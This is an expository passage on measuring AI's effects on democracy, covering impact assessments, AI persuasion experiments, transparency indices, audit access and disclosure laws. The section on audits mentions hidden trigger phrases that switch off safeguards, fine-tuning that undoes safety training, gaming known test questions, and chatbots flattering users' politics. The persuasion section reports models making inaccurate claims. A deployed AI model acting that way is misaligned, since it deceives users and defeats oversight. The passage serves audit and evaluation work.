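These tests of discussion all assume that good reasoning is part of democracy. On a rival view, which political theorists call aggregative, democracy is a way of counting what people want, regardless of how they came to want it. Flechtner acknowledges that an aggregative democrat would look for distortions in the counting and care less about the reasoning that precedes it.

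A deliberative democrat could complain that nobody in the constitution experiment discussed the statements, while an aggregative democrat could ask why a principle with 87% support should fail. Other theorists distrust both approaches because they value open conflict and fear that any fixed measure will decide in advance what counts as a good argument. Flechtner concedes that the DRI does not measure power, or forms of speech such as storytelling, which some of these theorists consider essential.

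V-Dem's solution of using a separate index for each conception of democracy would work here too. There is already some evidence that the Habermas Machine does well on the aggregative conception, since participants ranked its statements above those of human mediators. But a fair count also depends on who chooses the alternatives. For example, residents who prefer the machine's statement about the forest to a human mediator's have not been asked whether they would rather close the road.

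## Effects of AI systems on democracy

An AI system's effect on democracy depends on how and where people use it, so studying the model alone cannot measure it. For example, a statement that an AI mediator writes about a forest road might decide a council vote or change nothing, depending on who reads it, whether the council acts on it and what residents would have done otherwise. The same model can therefore have a large effect in one town and none in another.

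Claims about how AI systems affect democracy often fail to distinguish between exposure, effects on individuals and effects on institutions. Suppose a social media platform uses a model to rank news, and shortly before an election the model promotes a false report that some polling stations have closed. Exposure is how many people saw the report and how often. An effect on individuals is a change in what those people know, think or do because they saw it, such as staying at home on polling day. An effect on institutions is a change in how elections, courts, parliaments or the press work, such as an election giving a seat to a candidate who would have lost without the false report.

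Evidence that people saw AI-generated content does not establish that it affected them, because they may have ignored it. Even if it did affect individuals, it may not have affected an institution. For example, if the content discourages people from voting, the election result may stay the same because each side loses the same number of votes. An institution can also be harmed without anyone changing their mind. If a lobby group sends a parliamentary committee thousands of AI-written letters, the committee may no longer be able to tell what the public thinks.

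### Judging the risk in advance

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has published a method for assessing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers a system's whole life, starting before anyone uses it. It has no legal force, and governments and companies may use all or only parts of it. The platform could apply the method's four elements to its news ranking as follows.

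Context-based risk analysis comes first. The team describes the system's purpose and the people it could affect, then looks for risk factors in the setting where the system will operate, in its design and development, and in how the organisation will deploy it. Most of what a test of the model could reveal falls under design and development. The team then lists possible harms and decides how much further work they justify. It also considers some "zero questions", including whether an existing method would do the job better. For the platform, that method might be showing news in order of publication. The team can stop here if the risks are insignificant, or abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights.

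The second element is stakeholder engagement, in which the team consults people the system could affect. The team is meant to pay particular attention to those with little influence over the design, and to its own blind spots. For example, engineers in the capital might not know that speakers of a minority language get most of their election news from the platform.

In the risk and impact assessment, the team then examines how each harm could arise and how severe and likely it is. Finally, the team writes a mitigation plan. Avoiding a harm is the first choice, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier position, and compensating them. The platform could avoid some harms by keeping election notices out of the personalised ranking, or reduce them by having editors check popular reports. Restoration would be much harder once the polls had closed, and it is hard to see how a country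 could be compensated for a wrongly decided election. The team repeats the review as the system and its surroundings change.

### From four ratings to a risk level

HUDERIA rates each harm on four variables. *Scale* is how serious the harm is. *Scope* covers how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and how long the effects last. *Reversibility* is how far those people can return to their earlier position. These three make up the severity of the harm. The fourth variable, *probability*, is how likely the harm is to occur.

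The method does not specify how to combine the ratings. The table applies one possible rule to two harms from the news ranking, with invented ratings from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). A high rating for irreversibility means the harm is hard to undo.

| | Users see a narrower range of views | False report of closed polling stations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2 | 4 |
| Scope | 4 | 2 |
| Irreversibility | 2 | 4 |
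| Severity (average of the three) | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Probability | 3 | 1 |
| Severity × probability | 8.0 | 3.3 |

This rule makes the narrower range of views the greater risk. Another team might give priority to any very serious and irreversible harm, however unlikely, and would then put the false report first. Both teams would have used the same facts and followed the guidance.

The team can base some of the ratings on measurements. The platform's records show how many people use the news feed, and past incidents give some idea of how often it promotes false reports. False reports that polling stations are closed are probably too rare for a reliable estimate, so the team has to judge their probability. It also has to judge, rather than measure, whether losing a vote is twice as serious as seeing fewer opposing opinions. The ratings also depend on the heading under which a harm is assessed.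 For human rights, HUDERIA suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and mild harm to many, while for democracy and the rule of law it stresses wide and long-lasting effects. A false report that kept 2,000 people from voting could therefore rate high under human rights but low under democracy.

This freedom lets a small charity and a national ministry use the same method, but it makes their risk levels hard to compare. A company that assesses itself can choose the rule that suits it. The written ratings still help critics, because a rating of 2 for scale is easier to dispute than a general assurance that the company has considered the risks.

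### The assessment required by the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes a narrower assessment compulsory. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk system, and on organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe:

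- how they will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which people and groups it is likely to affect;
- the specific harms it could cause them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Organisations covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must send the results of their assessment to a supervisory authority and update the information when it changes. HUDERIA only suggests such steps, but it applies to any AI system. Article 27 would usually not cover a private platform that ranks news, because the platform is not a public body, a provider of public services, a lender or an insurer. The six parts of the Article 27 assessment also concern harm to people and groups. An assessor could cover damage to elections under the right to vote, but HUDERIA lists democracy and the rule of law as separate areas of concern.

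The duty to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, mainly because the technical standards were not ready (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

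A related method for researchers who apply for EU funding does not use the kind of arithmetic in the table. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, presents it as advice, not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that it rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, without using numbers or averaging across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a very high risk to equal treatment. The method still requires someone to decide where "medium" ends and "high" begins.

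### What the persuasion experiments found

Experiments can show whether an AI system changes what people think, whereas impact assessments estimate harm before it happens. Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025.

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK. Each rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models and rated it again. The models argued for positions on 707 issues, and a conversation lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers calculated the effect as

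effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in a control group

The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Instructions mattered more, with an effect of 10.6 points when a model was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Testing a model under one set of instructions can therefore underestimate how persuasive a campaign could make it.

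More persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive choices would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up.

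This does not establish that false claims cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the set-ups, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that produces many claims quickly may simply make more mistakes.

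*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that in the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved preferences towards the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed that candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the chatbot for Harris shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

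Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, where the effect exceeded 10 points. People probably hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about an unfamiliar ballot measure. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told them all to stick to facts.

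Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

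Speed and length explain much of the difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. When the study measured behaviour, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

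However, people may resist a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports another 2026 experiment, in which ChatGPT's corrections of misconceptions about economics persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

### From a paid experiment to an election

These experiments give good evidence that a conversation with AI can change political opinions. Predicting an election from them requires several further quantities. For a contest between two candidates, a rough calculation is

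change in margin = 2 × voters × share reached × share who switch × share of switches that last

Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Suppose that a million people vote, 5% of them talk to a campaign's chatbot, 2% of those switch sides, and a third of the switches last until polling day. The margin changes by about 670 votes, or 0.07 percentage points. If the chatbot instead reaches 30% of voters on the last day and every switch lasts, the margin changes by 12,000 votes, or 1.2 points, which would decide a close election. These figures are invented, and the two results differ only because of reach and timing, which the experiments were not designed to measure.

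The share of voters who switch candidates is also uncertain. A voter whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 points will probably still vote for Trump. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, but that figure measures votes, so it can't be compared directly with a three-point shift on a preference scale.

It is hard to predict how many people political conversations with AI would reach, because the researchers paid participants. Those in the *Science* study could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but continued for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting, though they had already set aside time for a survey. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would choose such demanding conversations in ordinary life. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note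 that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters.

Voters also hear from the other side. Two equally persuasive chatbots on opposing sides could each change thousands of minds and still cancel each other out in the result. The effect could also be larger in a real election than in the experiment. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and people might be less guarded with a chatbot that hid its purpose.

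### Counting advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Spending on AI-generated advertisements gives some indication of voters' exposure to AI in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024, and that about 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose its use.

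None of these figures measures influence. Spending shows how hard campaigns tried to reach voters, not how many watched or what they thought afterwards. Measuring the effect of AI also requires comparing each advertisement with what the campaign would have shown without it, which varies. Some campaigns used AI instead of buying stock footage. If a campaign would otherwise have shown the same message over a real picture of a factory, AI may have saved money without changing any votes. But the campaign behind a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate could not have filmed the real candidate giving it.

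The disclosure rate is a useful measure of openness but not of harm, since an undisclosed picture of a factory may mislead nobody and a labelled deepfake may still damage its target. The 70% also covers only videos that the researchers identified, so if undisclosed videos are harder to find, the true undisclosed share is higher. The results of the *Science* study do not show how much harm these videos do, because they concern text conversations, where people can argue back, unlike with a video.

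A campaign could measure the influence of AI by making two versions of an advertisement, one with AI and one without, and showing each to randomly chosen districts. Surveys in the two sets of districts would show the difference AI made to opinion. The election results would show the difference in votes, though only if there were enough districts to separate a small effect from chance.

### Attributing a change to one system

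Without such an experiment, attributing a change in a democracy to one AI system requires similar elements. According to Mentxaka and colleagues, a causal claim needs a specified intervention, an outcome, a comparison and defensible assumptions that link the comparison to the cause. Explaining why a model ranked one article above another provides none of these. It clarifies the model's output but does not show what would have happened to voters under another ranking.

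A platform could create a comparison by introducing its system at different times in different places. Suppose it starts using the new news ranking in region A in March and in region B in September. In surveys, the share of people who trust the election authority falls from 60% to 54% in region A between February and August, and from 62% to 60% in region B. The estimated effect is

(54 − 60) − (60 − 62) = −4 percentage points

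Subtracting the change in region B removes whatever affected both regions, such as a national scandal. The estimate assumes that trust in region A would otherwise have fallen by the same 2 points. That assumption would fail if there were a local scandal in region A, or if people in region B heard rumours from friends in region A. A drop in trust in region B soon after September would strengthen the case against the ranking.

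Data from the platform provide a further check. If only 20% of the people in region A use the news feed, and the ranking affects nobody else, their trust must have fallen by 20 points to lower the average by 4. A fall that large would be surprising, so either the effect spread to people who do not use the feed or something else caused much of the decline. To tell which, investigators would need records of who saw what, and usually only the platform holds them. HUDERIA already recommends introducing systems gradually to catch harm early. If the platform also chose the order of the regions at random, a gradual introduction would produce much better evidence about causes.

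Platforms can assign individual users at random to an old or a new ranking. This gives precise estimates of the effect on each user but can miss effects on politics as a whole. If politicians start making angrier speeches because the new ranking rewards them, users in both groups hear the speeches, so comparing the groups does not reveal this effect.

Some harms may be too diffuse for any of these designs to detect. For example, people might gradually stop believing genuine videos because they know AI can fake them. Such a change would come from many systems at once, spread over years and reach people who had never used any of them, so there would be no unaffected group to compare them with. Comparing countries on an index such as V-Dem's does not solve the problem, because much else in their politics changes while they adopt AI. Mentxaka and colleagues cite evidence that the relationship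 between AI development and the quality of democracy depends on a country's political and institutional conditions, so an average across countries could hide opposite effects.

This objection limits what anyone can prove about a single system. A company cannot infer that its system is harmless from the lack of a measured effect, nor can a critic blame AI for a fall in trust merely because the two coincided. Researchers can still test parts of the suspected mechanism, for example by showing some people a series of fakes and checking whether they then doubt a genuine video more than people who weren't shown the fakes. If a government waits for proof of the whole effect, the harm may be beyond repair by then. Whether to act earlier depends on how much risk it will accept of acting needlessly or too late, and Mentxaka and colleagues are right that causal evidence cannot determine which trade-offs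 are legitimate.

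## Transparency: what evaluators need to see

A platform that holds the only records of who saw which article can decide whether anyone else learns what its news ranking does. Evaluators of every quality discussed so far face some version of this problem. The term "transparent" is more useful when applied to a specific question. A system is transparent on a question if an outsider can get the information needed to answer it. For example, a bank that publishes its approval rates by sex lets anyone check demographic parity, but those rates don't show whether the women it rejected would have repaid.

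Explainability is narrower than transparency and concerns how well someone can say why a system produced a particular output. A welfare office could score applicants with a short table of points that anyone can follow, and still keep secret how many of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong. Conversely, Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias in the hospital software without explaining any single patient's score.

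Some companies release models with open weights, which means anyone can download the numbers the model learned in training. People can then run and alter the model, but they do not learn what it was trained on or how customers use it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI asks for.

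### Five kinds of access

| What the evaluator can see | What it helps to measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Which definition of bias the developer used, and on whom it tested the system | Whether the account is accurate |
| Answers to the evaluator's own queries | How often answers follow a stereotype, or change with a person's name | How often real users meet the problem |
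| Weights and training data | What the model has learned, and how the data portray each group | What happens to people |
| Records of use | Who saw what, and how often staff overruled the system | What happened to those people afterwards |
| Outcomes for the people affected | Error rates, calibration, harm by group | Often, the cause |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least the ability to query a system, because queries give concrete evidence of how that system behaves, whatever its inner workings, and pose less risk to the developer than stronger access.

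The hospital software shows how much that minimum can miss. The tool did not use race, so an auditor who entered the same patient twice, once as Black and once as White, would have seen identical scores and found no bias. A document stating that the tool predicted spending would have hinted at the bias, but the auditor could have measured it only with the patients' later health records.

### What queries leave unanswered

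*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against relying on queries. It distinguishes "black-box" access (querying the model), "white-box" access (full access to the model's internals) and "outside-the-box" access (information about how the developer built, tested and deployed it).

Testers who can only query a model cannot try every possible input. They have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss rare failures, such as a hidden phrase that switches off the model's safeguards. Queries also test the product as a whole. If a chatbot never insults disabled people, the reason may be the model itself or a separate filter that blocks the insults, and a tester who sees only the final answers cannot tell which. The difference matters to a company that wants to use the model without the filter. A developer who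 knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons is little help, because the explanations language models give tend not to match how they reached their answers.

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, which is much faster than guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a harmful ability remains beneath the safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Outside-the-box access, such as information about who rated the model's answers during training, also helps. If the raters all came from one narrow group, an auditor knows which biases to look for first.

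White-box methods are less convincing for some of the qualities discussed here. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, that would be strong evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to those views. But a competent chatbot's internal state will usually encode what a user has just said, so the auditor would still have to compare answers to learn whether the user's politics affected them.

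Developers object that wider access could leak a model worth billions, or put it in the hands of criminals. Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and they reply to the worry about leaks with several ways to inspect a model that never leaves the company's computers:

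- The auditor sends analyses through a restricted connection, and the company's servers run them on the real weights.
- The auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones.
- The auditor works in a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.
- Contracts and professional rules punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

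Each of these ways of giving access carries some risk. A skilled auditor could reconstruct the model's weights from some combinations of internal results, and nobody has yet designed a connection that is flexible, thorough and secure. That is a reason to grant access in stages, starting with documents and queries and adding more when the stakes are high or the first results look odd. The first stage may be enough for a low-stakes tool, such as one that sorts holiday photos.

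### Scoring companies on disclosure

The best-known attempt to measure transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, which scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 concern its use, including the number of users and how the company handles misuse.

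Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator, and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion and sent the results to the companies, which could correct or add to their disclosures. This last step raised scores by 9.7 points on average, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

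Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers also made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators the same and adding 55 new ones. The drop in participation is better evidence of a decline. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, gave figures for its computing power and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

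For measuring bias, the individual disclosures matter more than the total score. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. The index gives a point for each of these disclosures and also one for disclosing the water used in training, so two companies with the same total can differ greatly in what an auditor of bias could learn from them. Developers of open models scored better on average, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

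A company could answer all 100 questions in full, get many of the answers wrong, and still score 100. It could say that it trained its model on licensed newspapers when it used pirated books, and that it tested for bias in twelve languages when it tested in two. The scorers compare each disclosure with the indicator's criteria, not with the company's internal records, so two careful scorers would agree about false answers as readily as about true ones. The index is therefore a fairly reliable measure of how much companies disclose, but not of whether what they disclose is true.

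Detailed disclosures do make some lies easier to catch. Suppose the company says it ran 1,000 chips for 30 days. That is 720,000 chip-hours, and at 0.7 kilowatts per chip it comes to about 500,000 kilowatt-hours. If the company reports a tenth of that energy, something is wrong. Evaluators can't check the claim about newspapers with this kind of arithmetic. They would need access to the training data.

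### Reasons to withhold information

**Trade secrets.** A company may spend years learning which data make a good model, and publishing the details would let rivals benefit without doing the same work. Copyright lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet, though the public has less reason to respect that one. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, so disclosure on this scale is possible. But IBM sells to businesses and estimated the cost of its model at $10 million, and a company building the most advanced models may have more to lose. Showing the details to an auditor in confidence would resolve most of the concern about trade secrets.

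Sharing chatbot conversations with evaluators can compromise users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and deleting names doesn't always hide who wrote a conversation. Organizations can instead publish totals, as Anthropic has done from a million conversations, or run an outside evaluator's tests themselves and return only the results, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. The evaluator then has to know in advance what to ask and can't read an unusual case to find out what went wrong.

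Security is a strong reason to withhold model weights and working attacks, but a weaker reason to withhold general descriptions. A company cannot recall weights once they have leaked, and a detailed account of its defences may help someone get round them. Eight of the 13 companies in the index publish how they guard against theft of their weights. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason to withhold other information.

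**Leaked test items.** Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which may raise its score without changing how it treats people. But Blodgett and colleagues found the flaws in StereoSet and WinoBias only because they could read the items. A test's developers can publish some items and keep the rest private. If a model gets 95% on 200 published questions and 80% on 800 similar hidden ones, it has probably seen the published ones before.

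**Terms of use.** To test whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, a researcher has to ask for it, which looks to the company exactly like misuse. Companies therefore have a good reason to ban such requests in general. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that companies rarely state when research is exempt. OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely, but many researchers were still wary of testing its models because they could not tell what would get them into trouble. Some companies had also begun to use their terms to deter analysis, particularly of possible copyright violations.

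It proposes a safe harbour, a public promise by a company not to sue people or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith. Some companies already made such promises to people who look for security holes, but these did not cover other good-faith research, so a researcher who found that a chatbot demeaned women might not be protected. A safe harbour costs a company little and would help most with the cheap, adversarial testing that outsiders do well. However, it gives them no access beyond queries, and someone still has to decide which research was done in good faith.

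### Data on race, religion and health

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. European data protection law generally forbids organisations from processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, because such records have helped governments and employers persecute people. The law can therefore stop a company from collecting the data it needs to find out whether it discriminates.

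Guessing people's groups, for instance from their surnames, can distort an audit more than it may seem to. Suppose a tool flags 40% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size, and the auditor guesses wrong for a fifth of the people in each. The auditor will find rates of 36% and 24%. The wrong guesses reduce the measured gap from 20 points to 12, which makes the tool look fairer than it is.

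The AI Act originally made a narrow exception that let companies developing high-risk systems process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since late July, replaced it with Article 4a, which allows these companies to process such data when "strictly necessary" for that purpose. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main safeguards are that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and that the company limits re-use, keeps the data secure and deletes them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a also extends the exception to companies that develop or use other AI systems (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January to keep the exception narrow, according to the National Law Review.

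This removes one legal obstacle, but a company that has never asked its customers about their religion still has no data to test with, and customers may reasonably refuse to say. The duty to delete the data also makes the measurement harder to repeat. The exception applies to those who develop or use AI systems, so a journalist or an academic would need another legal ground to handle the same records.

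### What disclosure laws require

| Rule | Who discloses | What they disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Safety framework, report on each new model, critical incidents within 15 days | The public; incident reports go to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Such developers with revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, critical incidents within 72 hours | The public; incident reports go to the state |
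| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that choose to sign | Documentation of the model, its training and its data | Mainly regulators and companies that build on the model |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Data for studying risks to society in the EU | Researchers whom a regulator has approved |

The two American laws address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. A developer can comply with both without publishing any figures on bias or political slant. Unlike the index, California's law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's fine at up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for companies of this size.

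The EU's code helps companies show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Most of the documentation is not public, although the Act requires a public summary of the training content. Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on Wan and colleagues' index, mostly for information about how people may use the models. The delay to the Act's impact assessments also postpones developers' duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

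Of the four, the Digital Services Act is the most useful for studying effects on democracy. An approved researcher could ask a platform for records of who saw a false report about polling stations, which neither documentation nor queries would provide. The researcher has to apply first and explain why the study needs the data. The rule applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it does not cover every chatbot.

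### The American government's own test

Outsiders may also want to know how governments test AI models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release. They finished it around the start of August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, which left the public and much of the industry unaware of which models it covered, what its thresholds were and which "trusted partners" would get early access.

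Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on 1 September. The government released 132 pages that month, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October it declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), it withheld 60 pages in full, including the seven-page framework itself. The government's grounds include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

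There is a good reason to keep the test items secret. The order provides for a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and publishing its tasks could teach attackers something or let developers train their models to get a wanted score. That reason applies less clearly to the rules, such as who decides, by what procedure and under what legal authority. More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House for "the parameters of the process", according to Semafor. The government may also be publishing fewer results from its other tests. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to stop publishing its findings.

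Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, supports rigorous testing but fears that the administration could use the review to reward some companies and punish others. If the administration delays a model, outsiders will have no way to tell whether it did so because the model was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour.

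## Independent audit

An outsider who obtains a system's records still has to turn them into a finding that other people can rely on, usually through an audit. An audit has four parts: a criterion the system has to meet, evidence, an examiner who compares the two, and a consequence. In a financial audit, an accountant checks the company's books against accounting rules, and lenders refuse to lend if the accountant won't sign them. A researcher who finds that a chatbot writes warmer reference letters for women has only some of these parts. She has measured a difference, but she can't say whether the chatbot passes unless someone has set how large a difference is acceptable.

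An auditor may work for the company, work for a firm the company hires, or have no tie to it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of political bias were internal audits. Staff who run internal audits see the most and can get a fault fixed before release, but they answer to managers who want to release the product. ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an outside audit. The journalists chose their own question and published what they found, but they had to work from scores and public records. A commissioned audit falls between these two, and most laws that require audits rely on it.

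### An honest auditor with a paying client

A commissioned audit can lack independence even if the auditor is honest. Its independence depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, what the auditor can see and who decides whether to publish.

An audit report can mislead readers even when the auditor is honest and every number is correct, if the company being audited sets the terms. Suppose a company that sells hiring software asks five auditors how they would do the job and picks the one with the most lenient method. The company knows that the software favoured men in the spring and treated men and women alike in the autumn, so it asks for an audit of the autumn. It gives the auditor the software's scores but no records of who was hired. The contract also lets the company withhold the report if the results are bad.

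Payment by the audited company weakens an auditor's independence more slowly. Auditors want next year's contract, and strict ones lose clients to lenient ones, so after a few years fewer strict auditors may remain even if nobody has lied. Some auditors do lie, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's audit law, cites research on air pollution that found false data from both regulated firms and third-party auditors.

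A regulator could deal with much of this by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund, fixing the scope of each audit in advance and receiving every report directly. But a randomly assigned auditor may know little about the software, and an audit with a fixed scope will miss any fault that whoever set the scope did not foresee.

### What New York requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that screen applicants for jobs or employees for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

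If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios (each group's selection rate relative to the highest one) for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The city's rule includes an invented example with 2,571 applicants, and these are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
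| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

An audit by sex alone would have found almost no difference, but the combined groups differ by up to 11 percentage points. Only one ratio in the example is below 0.8, the level that American agencies treat as a warning sign, and it is based on 17 women. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate. In this example they could leave out the ratios for three of the 14 combined groups, including the group of 17 women.

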